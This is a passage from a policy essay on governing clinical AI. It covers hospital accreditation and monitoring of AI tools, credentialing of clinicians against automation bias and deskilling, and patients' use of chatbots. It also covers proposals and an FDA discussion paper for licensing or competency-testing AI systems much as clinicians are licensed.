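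Every detection tool raises some false alarms, and a product review would have allowed for that. The extra work came from letting the treating clinicians see the unreviewed result. The hospital can change that setting. Under the ACR's practice standard, facilities should consider whether AI results go straight into the record or wait for a physician's review.

Another interviewee had spoken to a radiologist who had already deployed AI tools. The radiologist thought that a CE mark, which a device needs for sale in Europe, meant that a tool would work on the hospital's own data. An accreditor that asks for local test results would quickly expose this mistake.

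In *Clinically Aligned AI Governance*, Divakaran (2026) argues that failures in healthcare AI come less from gaps in regulation than from hospitals' failure to put rules into practice. One example is a model that predicted when surgical patients could go home, which recommended unsafe discharges after its data drifted and nobody was monitoring it. Another is the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed most cases of sepsis in an outside evaluation. Divakaran reviewed documents and published cases but did not count failures, so the paper can't establish that hospitals are the main source of them. Still, the discharge model had a fault that only the hospital was in a position to notice.

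### Whether accreditation improves care

The evidence that outside inspection makes hospitals safer is modest. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam and colleagues, BMJ, 2018) used the records of more than four million Medicare patients to compare 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected instead.

| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited | State-inspected |
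|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 15 common medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Readmissions, same conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Deaths, six common types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, same surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in medical readmissions met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those with another private accreditor.

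The results of this study suggest that private inspection of hospitals adds little over government inspection. This is uncertain, because hospitals choose their inspector and the state-inspected ones are more often small and rural. The results do not show that inspection itself is useless, since both groups had passed an inspection against Medicare's conditions.

Barnett, Olenski and Jena made a neater comparison in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (JAMA Internal Medicine, 2017). Hospitals do not know which week the Joint Commission will survey them, so patients admitted that week should be much like those admitted shortly before or after. At 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, 7.03% of Medicare patients admitted during a survey week died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks on either side. After adjustment,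 the gap was 0.12 percentage points overall and 0.38 points in major teaching hospitals.

The most likely explanation is that staff take more care when someone is watching, although the researchers could not identify what the staff did differently. If so, inspection affects patients, but part of the effect ends when the surveyors leave.

AI accreditation might do better on this point. A surveyor cannot find out how carefully nurses washed their hands months before the visit, but software can record every output. In its practice standard, the ACR asks facilities to log each time a user accepts, rejects or overrides a result. An accreditor who sampled those logs could judge months of ordinary work. The first awards are only months old, too recent for anyone to have studied whether any AI accreditation programme improves patients' outcomes.

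### How many hospitals test their AI

Hospitals' survey answers suggest that many were not testing their tools when these programmes began. Nong and colleagues (Health Affairs, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used AI or other predictive models, and most of those used models from the company that supplied their electronic record system. Palmieri and colleagues report that 61% of the hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy locally and only 44% had used their own data to check for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins and members of larger health systems were more likely to have tested.

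The numbers have since risen. The federal health technology office's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) reports that in the 2024 survey, about four in five hospitals using predictive AI said they evaluated it for accuracy, and about three-quarters said they evaluated it for bias. Both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports. An "evaluation" could be a careful study or a quick check, and the percentages don't show whether a bad result ever led a hospital to drop a tool.

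In interviews that Ganesh and colleagues held between March 2024 and March 2025, a radiologist at an American academic centre described realising that a department has five AI tools and is not really tracking the quality of any. A physicist at another such centre said the hospital was still writing its AI policy. One British interviewee said getting a tool through the initial approvals takes so much work that monitoring becomes an afterthought. Volunteers did much of the work, and some were medical students or residents who would soon move on. Several interviewees said manufacturers were reluctant to offer trial periods.

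Committees also did not always use their power to refuse a tool. One American interviewee's committee preferred to ask for better justification, partly because it feared that colleagues would bypass it if it refused too forcefully. Others described stricter committees with several rounds of thresholds. Nearly all the American interviewees worked at academic centres, and the researchers sought out people with experience of AI governance, so ordinary hospitals probably do less to govern AI.

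This weakens the argument that relies on the hospital's power to switch a tool off, since a hospital that does not measure performance will not know when to use that power. But it also strengthens the case for an outside requirement. Volunteers who want a budget for monitoring would find it much easier to persuade the hospital's executives if accreditation, and so Medicare payment, depended on monitoring.

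Such a requirement would have to be clear, because the interviewees already complained that too many bodies were issuing overlapping advice. In the launch announcement reprinted by MedWrench, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, predicted that confusion would fall greatly because the Joint Commission's certificate closely matches CHAI's playbooks. That may be true for hospitals that follow those two bodies, but a radiology department must now also consider the ACR's programme.

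### The problem of small hospitals

Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, according to Palmieri and colleagues, and many are in rural areas with little money. Under the Joint Commission's guidance, a hospital should have executives with AI expertise, a committee drawn from several professions, and continuous monitoring. A small hospital is more likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor's assurances. If the certificate became compulsory in its present form, such a hospital might produce the documents without doing much testing, or give up useful tools.

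Money would solve only part of this, because small hospitals also have few cases. Suppose a hospital tests a program on the 20 patients who had a brain haemorrhage last year, and the program detects the haemorrhage in 18 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. However carefully the hospital ran the test, it could not tell whether the program was excellent or poor. Checking for bias would mean dividing those 20 patients into smaller groups.

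CHAI has proposed a network of private assurance laboratories that would test algorithms on behalf of many hospitals. Palmieri and colleagues support the general idea of doing much of this work once instead of repeating it at each hospital. They point out that hospitals rely on state licensing agencies instead of assessing every doctor's competence from scratch, and that no such agency exists for AI. The Biden administration favoured the laboratories. The Trump administration opposes them, and the worry is that a private coalition with many industry members could entrench the dominant vendors and become an unofficial regulator.

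That worry about who controls the laboratories is reasonable, but public funding and a board without vendors would avoid most of the problem. A more basic limit is that a laboratory works from data and doesn't observe how a system is used on a ward. It could gather the cases that a small hospital lacks, but it could not find out whether the night staff at a particular hospital respond to the alarms.

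Regional help could cover some of what is left. The ACR's practice standard allows a practice to fill some of the required roles through its parent organisation, the vendor or a regional partnership. Vendor support is the weakest of these options because the vendor would be helping to judge its own product. A larger hospital nearby has no such conflict and may already use the same tool.

Britain's experience suggests that it matters what the hospitals share. In 2020 the government paid for stroke-detection AI across the National Health Service in England, but did not provide staff to check the software. People interviewed by Ganesh and colleagues reported that hospitals adopted and governed these tools very differently, depending on local resources. Some wanted the health service or an independent body to monitor performance centrally. Others wanted hospitals to publish what they find, but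 fear of liability and reputational damage discourages this.

Accreditors could also ask less of some hospitals than of others. In *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026), Joint Commission leaders say they designed the certificate to work for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics. Lower demands on small hospitals would be hard to justify for dangerous tools, because a missed haemorrhage does as much harm in a rural clinic as in a teaching hospital. It makes more sense to vary the demands with the risk of the tool, as the Joint Commission's guidance already does for monitoring. A small hospital could then use a scheduling program with few formalities but would need proper monitoring for a program that reads brain scans.

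The hospitals that struggle most to monitor such a program may also gain most from it, for example because they have no radiologist on duty at night. Strict requirements therefore make sense only if small hospitals can get the monitoring from someone else. Participants in a 2022 workshop of radiologists' organisations wanted both local teams and external bodies to monitor AI, with credentialing and reimbursement as incentives (*Proceedings From the 2022 ACR-RSNA Workshop on Safety, Effectiveness, Reliability, and Transparency*). A laboratory or registry would then do the statistics, and insurers could pay hospitals for taking part. The small hospital would still have to ensure the right scans reach the software, watch how its staff use the results, and have someone on duty who can turn the software off.

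## Credentialing the person who uses the system

Even in a well-run hospital, a cleared AI product depends on the clinician who reads its output and decides what to do. Hospitals already check clinicians who want to use an unfamiliar technology, such as robotic surgery.

### How a surgeon gains a new privilege

In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and uses hand controllers to move instruments inside the patient. Each hospital decides through privileging which operations a surgeon may do with the robot.

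Before using a surgical robot, surgeons normally have to show that they can operate without one. *What credentials are required for robotic‐assisted surgery in reconstructive and functional urology?* lists general requirements that include an unrestricted licence, existing privileges for the open or keyhole version of the operation, and at least 20 such operations in the past 12 months with acceptable results. *Robotic surgery governance structures* summarises one guideline for the training that follows, in which surgeons attend teaching sessions, watch operations, practise in a laboratory and then operate on cadavers or animals. They then operate on patients under a proctor, an experienced surgeon who watches and judges their first cases.

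At Deaconess Hospital in Indiana, the head of surgery reviews the proctoring results and makes a recommendation to the credentials committee. The West Virginia hospital group CAMC (2019) limits a surgeon's privilege to the procedures requested and related ones of the same complexity. Harder operations require a new request, with more training and proctoring. CAMC prefers surgeons to complete the proctored cases within 30 days of receiving the privilege and allows at most 90, presumably so that the training is still fresh.

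To renew a surgeon's credentials, Deaconess expects 20 robotic cases every two years. A surgeon who falls short must do one case under a proctor, and a surgeon with fewer than three cases must start the credentialing process again.

Other bodies set different numbers, and *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* reports that no universal, mandatory standard exists. The Society of Urologic Robotic Surgeons recommends three to five proctored cases and then 20 to 24 cases a year, at least twice the Deaconess minimum. The same review puts the learning curve at more than 150 cases, although keyhole experience, simulator practice and structured supervision can shorten it to 12 to 15 for some procedures. A surgeon could therefore finish the proctored cases well before becoming proficient.

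It is also unclear how much the process protects patients. The *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery (2024)* supports credentialing but acknowledges that no data link it to surgeons' performance or patients' outcomes. People designing credentials for AI users could therefore copy a detailed procedure from robotic surgery, but they would have little evidence that it works.

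### Credentials for particular AI tools

In June 2026, the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) published a white paper, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), that suggests a similar credential for AI. It points out that a new instrument mainly requires new hand skills, whereas AI requires the judgement to understand the tool's limits, recognise possible bias, interpret the output correctly and know when to override it. Because surgeons often cannot examine a model's reasoning, the white paper puts more weight on certified training in the tool's known failures and proper uses than on repeated practice.

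The credential would cover a specific tool. In one of the paper's examples, a surgeon takes a risk score that was validated for planned hernia repairs, applies it to an emergency trauma patient and gets a badly wrong estimate. A general course on AI would not have taught the surgeon which patients the score was meant for. Hospitals would look to specialty societies for guidance on training, much as they now rely on specialty boards.

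Hashimoto and colleagues also see a legal use for the certificate. It would give patients a simple fact about their surgeon's competence. A surgeon who used a tool without holding the certificate, and did not tell the patient so, might have failed to obtain informed consent even if the surgery met the usual standard.

The proposal is tentative and specifies no hours of training, pass mark, supervised cases or renewal period. A pass-or-fail certificate would also hide differences among the surgeons who pass. The paper proposes safeguards beyond the certificate, since a certified clinician could still use a tool designed for Crohn's disease on a patient with ulcerative colitis, a related condition. Developers would build in limits that prevent such mistakes, and hospitals would oversee daily use the way hospital pharmacists oversee drugs.

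*From Agents to Governance* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what an examiner could test, because it pairs each skill for clinicians who use large language models with something an examiner could observe. For example, the clinician should find and correct an invented reference or a wrong dose in a draft by checking the draft against the patient's laboratory results and trusted guidelines. Ordinary clinicians would need only the basic skills, while smaller groups would learn to assess bias or manage updates. The framework still needs validation, but a hospital could set this kind of exercise quite cheaply.

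### Bills that rely on the professional licence

Some state legislators have sought to oversee the use of AI through professional licences rather than hospital credentials. In *Governing AI in Mental Health*, Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues (2025) reviewed 793 state bills introduced between January 2022 and May 19, 2025. They judged that 143 of these could affect AI in mental health care, and 20 of the 143 had become law. Seventeen of the 143 gave professional licensing boards some oversight of AI, and 12 tied violations directly to professional discipline.

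Several bills in Illinois, Louisiana and Nevada would require clinicians to verify AI output used in care or in messages to patients. Bills in Oklahoma, Texas, Rhode Island and Massachusetts would go further and require a professional to supervise or continuously monitor the AI. Proposals in Massachusetts and Rhode Island would also have the licensing board approve clinical uses.

Licensing makes these duties enforceable, because a clinician who ignores them could lose the right to practise. But clinicians may be unable to fulfil a duty to verify. Shumate and colleagues warn that they may lack the expertise and resources to judge an algorithm's reliability or detect its biases, and could take on too much of the liability. Such laws also do not cover people without licences, such as life coaches, or companies that sell a chatbot as a wellness product. As a result, the strictest rules could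 apply to the people most likely to use AI responsibly.

### How often clinicians catch wrong advice

The argument for credentialing users starts with the clinician, who is the last person able to stop a wrong output from harming a patient. Some clinicians do this better than others. If training can improve the weaker ones, a test can identify who is good enough, and the skill lasts until the next test, a hospital can reduce harm by restricting the tool to those who pass.

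In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how well radiologists resist bad advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on the BI-RADS scale, the standard measure of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed a new AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

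| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of readers performed almost equally when the system's suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, the very experienced readers did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones. A test that contained only correct suggestions would have missed this difference. But even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong, so it would be unsafe to rely on an experienced reader as the main protection.

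The figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the AI erred far more often than systems in clinical use do and that no patient's care depended on the answers. Diagnostic Imaging adds that the researchers did not compare these readings with readings made without AI, so some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read.

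Sánchez describes a smaller experiment that did make that comparison, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Training radiologists to question the software's marks would not prepare them for this, because the software had not marked these cancers.

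Clinicians also defer to people. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A course on how AI works may therefore miss part of the problem, which is how doctors weigh any confident opinion when they are unsure.

Some faults are invisible to an individual user, however skilled. When researchers evaluated the Epic Sepsis Model across 38,455 hospital stays, only 12% of its alerts were correct. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can reject a false one but cannot easily work out how often the alerts are false. When the model misses a case, the doctor has no alert to judge. Credentialing each doctor would therefore not replace the hospital's monitoring.

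### Whether tests identify better clinicians

Reasonable evidence suggests that a good test of a doctor can help predict patients' outcomes. In a study by Birkmeyer and colleagues (New England Journal of Medicine, 2013), 20 surgeons in Michigan each submitted a video of themselves performing a keyhole gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons rated each video without knowing who was operating. The bottom quarter of surgeons by rated skill had a complication rate of 14.5%, compared with 5.2% for the top quarter.

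Gray and colleagues (JAMA, 2024) made a similar comparison for a written examination, using data on 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and about 455,000 hospital stays by Medicare patients. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the board examination were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. The doctors' ratings from their residency programmes showed no such association.

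A credential based on proctoring relies on one colleague's opinion, and colleagues may be reluctant to fail someone they know. An examination, or a video that strangers rate, avoids much of that problem. However, both studies are observational, so they show that better-rated doctors had better results, not that requiring the test would improve care.

Machines may be able to help measure users' skill. *Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery* reports that the movements of surgeons' hand controllers predicted both the surgeon's expertise and clinical outcomes. Researchers in Japan recorded the controllers' positions once a second during one step of 98 operations. The override logs that the ACR asks radiology facilities to keep could serve a similar purpose for AI users, provided that someone later establishes whether the radiologist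 or the AI was right.

None of this research tested how well doctors handle AI. An examination modelled on the mammography experiment, with wrong suggestions hidden among correct ones, would at least measure that skill. A hospital would still need to find out whether doctors who pass make fewer mistakes with real patients.

### Whether training protects against bad advice

The most direct evidence comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors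 into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This gap is averaged over all six cases, including three in which the second group's advice was sound. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the wrong advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points on average. Using the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted it.

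Twenty hours of training did not make these physicians safe from bad advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. An error rate of one case in two is far higher than a hospital should accept from a product.

Training may do more to help doctors benefit from good advice. An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also trained all its participants in Pakistan and then gave half of them access to a language model. The 58 physicians who finished averaged 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it. By contrast, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found almost no benefit for 50 American physicians, whose median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without.

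The training may not explain the difference, because the American physicians started from a much higher score and had less room to improve. Both groups in the Pakistani trial had taken the training, so the trial measured the effect of access to the model, not of the training. A trial that randomly assigned the course would show whether the training helps, and a hospital system could run one while introducing a new tool.

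In both trials, the model alone also did better than the physicians using it. It led by 11.5 percentage points in Pakistan, and in the American trial it scored 92%. The trials used written cases and models released in 2023 and 2024, but the result complicates the aim of a credential. Physicians who learn only to distrust AI will reject good advice as well as bad, and their patients may be worse off. The test would have to include cases where the clinician's first impression is wrong and the software is right.

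Even people who improve with AI may not know when it is helping. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. A student's sense of having used the advice well was therefore a poor guide, which is a good reason to test clinicians' performance instead of asking them whether they feel competent.

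A change in the workflow could help where training falls short. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both physicians and members of the public deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. A hospital could have the software withhold its suggestion until the clinician has recorded an opinion. This would take some time, and it suits a considered diagnosis better than an emergency alarm, but it would apply to everyone in the department, including those who have forgotten their training.

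### Whether the skill lasts

Credentialing usually assumes that practice maintains skill. AI may weaken that assumption, because a clinician can do many cases with the software while getting less practice working alone.

Budzyń and colleagues (Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025) looked for this effect in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The main measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had performed without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

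The detection rate in these unassisted examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). An association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The drop is large for doctors with so much experience, and it came soon after they began using AI.

The study's design cannot establish that AI caused the drop. Sánchez points out that it compared two periods without randomisation, so changes in the patients, the season or the general trend could explain some or all of the drop. The study also covered only one country and could not show whether any loss was permanent. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to start using the software later and compare everyone's unassisted work over a longer period.

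Patients may still gain overall while the software is running. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which similar software raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The loss of skill would matter most when the software fails, when the doctor moves to a clinic without it, or when the software misses a growth that an attentive doctor would have seen.

Until there is better evidence, a hospital could include some cases done without AI in each credential renewal. Requiring a minimum number of cases would not be enough, because a doctor could meet it while using AI for every case. The hospital would also have to decide how much unaided skill it needs. If it can switch a tool off at any time, its doctors should probably have enough skill to carry on safely without it.

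### Patients as users

None of these measures works for people who use AI without a clinician. Patients have no licence or hospital privileges to lose. A clinic can teach a patient to use a device it has prescribed, but nobody trains someone who opens a chatbot at home. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Among those who used AI for health information, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional.

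Bean and colleagues (Nature Medicine, 2026) tested how well members of the public do with this help. They randomly assigned 1,298 people to work through medical scenarios written by doctors, using either one of three language models or whatever method they would normally choose. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the scenarios covered ten conditions and that the models were GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3. Participants had to say what was wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital.

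Models given the medical scenarios directly identified the condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). The models alone chose the right action about 56% of the time, compared with about 44% for people using them. People who used search engines named the condition in more than 40% of cases, significantly more often than the chatbot users. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that chatbot users made no better decisions than people relying on traditional methods.

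Participants often did not know which details the model needed, and the model's replies often mixed good advice with bad. Some people ignored a correct diagnosis. Science News describes two participants who were given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. One told GPT-4o about suddenly developing "the worst headache ever", and the model advised urgent care. The other described a "terrible headache", and the model suggested that it was a migraine and advised rest in a dark room.

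Much of a doctor's skill lies in getting the right facts from patients who don't know which ones matter, such as whether a headache came on suddenly. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. When patients use a chatbot alone, the software has to elicit those facts.

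The participants were acting out scenarios, and people who are actually ill know more about their own symptoms and have more reason to persist. The models date from late 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the gap is so large that a high score on medical questions can't be taken as evidence that untrained people will get good advice.

Later tests of the software alone have a similar limitation. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases under 16 sets of conditions. The tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies, and for some patients with impending respiratory failure it recommended evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to an emergency department. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), found that changing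 the required answer format could raise a model's accuracy on a single case from 0% to 100%. The 52% figure is therefore an unreliable estimate of how often the tool would mislead real users, who would not ask for answers in a fixed format.

Bean's team concluded that developers should test these systems with diverse, real users before releasing them. Makers of some non-prescription medicines already have to show that ordinary shoppers can understand the label and decide correctly whether the drug is suitable for them. A comparable trial for a health chatbot would recruit people with no medical training, including some who read poorly or are frightened, and measure what they decide to do. Regulators could require such a trial for products sold for medical use. For general-purpose chatbots outside device regulation, the developer would currently decide whether to run one.

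## Licensing the AI system as if it were a clinician

When a patient uses AI without a clinician, there is nobody to credential. Some health policy researchers would therefore license the software itself, with the methods that states and hospitals already use for clinicians, such as examinations, supervised practice and discipline.

### The scheme of Bressman and colleagues

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (JAMA Internal Medicine, 2025), Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues set out a scheme for licensing AI systems as if they were clinicians. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human sign-off. Bressman and colleagues thought that full independence might still be too ambitious, but that device review was a poor fit for generative AI.

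Dattani (2025), in *From Software to Practitioner*, summarises proponents' reasons for licensing AI systems like clinicians. Developers update generative models often, whereas device review assumes a fixed version. One model may interpret scans, work out doses and counsel patients, so nobody can list all its uses on a label. Several companies may have built or extended the system, which makes it unclear who must answer to the regulator.

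The scheme copies each stage of a clinician's career, according to a summary by Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute.

| Stage | Clinician | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Accredited degree and national board examinations | Technical tests of predefined competencies |
| Residency | Supervised clinical training | Supervised pilot in accredited health systems |
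| Scope of practice | Permitted services, patients and degree of independence | Permitted functions, patients and degree of autonomy, with guidance on supervision |
| Local privileges | Hospital permits particular procedures and can suspend privileges | Hospital's AI committee permits particular functions and can switch the model off |
| Re-testing | Continuing education and periodic tests | Updated tests every year and reports of clinical performance |
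| Discipline | State board can fine, suspend or revoke a licence, or order retraining | Board can impose probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke a licence |

The closest human precedents are nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who do some tasks alone and others under a doctor's supervision. If a board licensed an AI system to interpret scans and adjust doses, a hospital could still limit it to interpreting scans, just as it may refuse a licensed surgeon privileges for a particular operation.

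Bressman and colleagues would prefer a new federal board to run all this, but existing bodies could share the work. The FDA would keep its role before release, so that developers would not have to meet 50 states' separate requirements. Selected health systems would run the residencies, and state medical boards would handle complaints, with a federal body to keep their standards consistent.

Annual re-testing is more than most doctors face, and a public database would list disciplined models. Trang (2025) reports in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* that developers would obtain the licence for the base model. This is the weak point, because tests of a model alone reveal little about a product with its own instructions, safeguards and interface. The residency and the hospital's checks would make up for some of this. A company could still build a new product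 on a licensed model and present the licence as evidence for software that no examiner had seen.

### A licence for one setting

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel avoid that problem in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (JAMA, April 2026). Their framework is mainly for agents, AI systems that plan and carry out steps without supervision. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department, funded by fees from developers. The office's certificates would bind the states.

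In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gave the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians and wants an AI system to provide primary care. The system must first match or beat the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialty examination. It then sees a set number of patients at the clinic while human clinicians review the cases. If it does well, it gets a licence to take histories and recommend next steps at that clinic, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence expires after one or two years unless the office renews it.

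This licence covers a particular use with particular patients, so it reflects much of what a local validation would find. It requires a great deal of repeated work, though the office could reduce this by asking for a long trial at the first few clinics and a shorter one at similar clinics afterwards. The clinic in the example has almost nobody to review the cases, but clinicians elsewhere could do it remotely if someone paid them.

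Bergman accepts autonomous AI because of the shortage of doctors. Bergman argues that AI that helps existing clinicians work faster can't make up for tens of thousands of missing physicians, but a system that handles routine cases alone could. This is a good argument that the benefits may be large, but it leaves open whether an examination and a supervised trial can show that the system is safe enough.

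### The FDA's competency tests

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that borrows from these proposals and cites Bergman's, but keeps AI within device law. On its page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA stresses that the paper is not draft guidance and changes no policy. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the approaches discussed.

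Device reviewers normally test software on a representative sample of inputs. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA is concerned generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical. The agency is therefore considering competence tests like those used for doctors. Unlike Bressman and colleagues, the FDA would test the finished product rather than the foundation model alone. The law firm WSGR explains that a product's prompts, safeguards, workflow and interface can affect how it performs.

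How much evidence a product needs would depend on its place on a grid. One axis is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how badly a wrong output could hurt someone who relied on it.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, even though the software takes no action itself. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment on its own for a stroke. Telling users to talk to their doctor would not lower a product's ranking. Software for patients may rank higher than the same software for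 professionals, because patients cannot check the output.

The grid improves on a simple rule that a human must approve every decision, because it separates how independently the software acts from how dangerous a mistake would be. But a developer still can't work out what a given position on the grid requires. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not match the grid to the three device classes or state how much testing each part requires. The FDA's paper also does not settle which functions count as devices.

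The tests would start with benchmarking, which means running the product through many prepared cases without involving patients. The FDA lists ten elements and would choose among them based on the product's use and risk.

| Group | Element | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Prompt escalation, without sending everyone to hospital |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and gradual drift, without needless refusals |
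| Safety | Handling uncertainty | No false confidence on disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions and no premature conclusions |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, and implausible values |
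| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clear, considerate language that does not encourage automation bias |
| Generalizability | Reliability | Consistent answers when testers repeat or reword a question |
| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Results by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Agents only | Acting safely | Recognition of tool errors, and a human check before irreversible steps |

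The FDA would then ask for clinical confirmation in one or more of five forms. A manufacturer could run the product on stored data from real patients. In a "shadow deployment", the product would run alongside ordinary care with its output hidden from the staff. Trained actors could play patients, or clinicians could judge the product's performance on real cases. The most demanding form is a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, but not every product would need one.

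The test with actors could be especially useful for chatbots. Bean and colleagues found that models that did well alone did badly when members of the public had to describe symptoms to them, and a benchmark of written cases would miss this. WSGR adds that the FDA is asking whether to judge the human and the AI as a team, and whether to compare a product with the care patients would otherwise get, which may be a long wait or no care at all. That is the right comparison for Bergman's rural clinic, because a product that does slightly worse than a good doctor could still help people who have no doctor.

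Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is less impressed, arguing that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. Lenz also notes that the paper does not explain how a manufacturer should set the standard its product must meet, and that the FDA has yet to decide how many cases a test needs. These criticisms are fair, and the missing standard is a serious problem because developers would not know what score is good enough on each of the ten elements. Even so, testing a product on all ten would produce far more evidence than comparing it with a predicate device.

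The FDA has so far moved cautiously. Innolitics describes UpDoc, a product the agency cleared in December 2025, in which a language model conducts the conversation but a fixed protocol underlies it. UpDoc is an exception to Mesko's report that no device on the FDA's list uses a large language model, but it is far from an independent AI doctor.

### What passing an examination proves

A medical licensing examination covers a tiny part of what a doctor will meet in practice. Examiners treat a pass as evidence about the rest, which works reasonably well because several assumptions are usually true of doctors.

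One assumption is that the candidate worked out the answers instead of remembering them. A model may have already seen the questions, because its training text can include public tests. In its paper, the FDA acknowledges this problem, and also that a public test stops being useful once most models score near the top. The agency asks whether independent bodies could keep secret sets of cases, as examination boards do for people, which would be a practical solution to both problems.

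A harder problem is that licensing exams rely on human abilities tending to come together. A doctor who can answer a question about kidney failure has also spent years with patients, can usually tell when someone is confused or frightened, and knows to ask again if an answer makes no sense. The exam doesn't need to test these abilities, because almost everyone who sits it has them. When Gray and colleagues found that doctors with higher board scores had fewer patient deaths, all of the doctors had been through medical school and a residency, so we can't assume the result holds for software that learned in a very different way.

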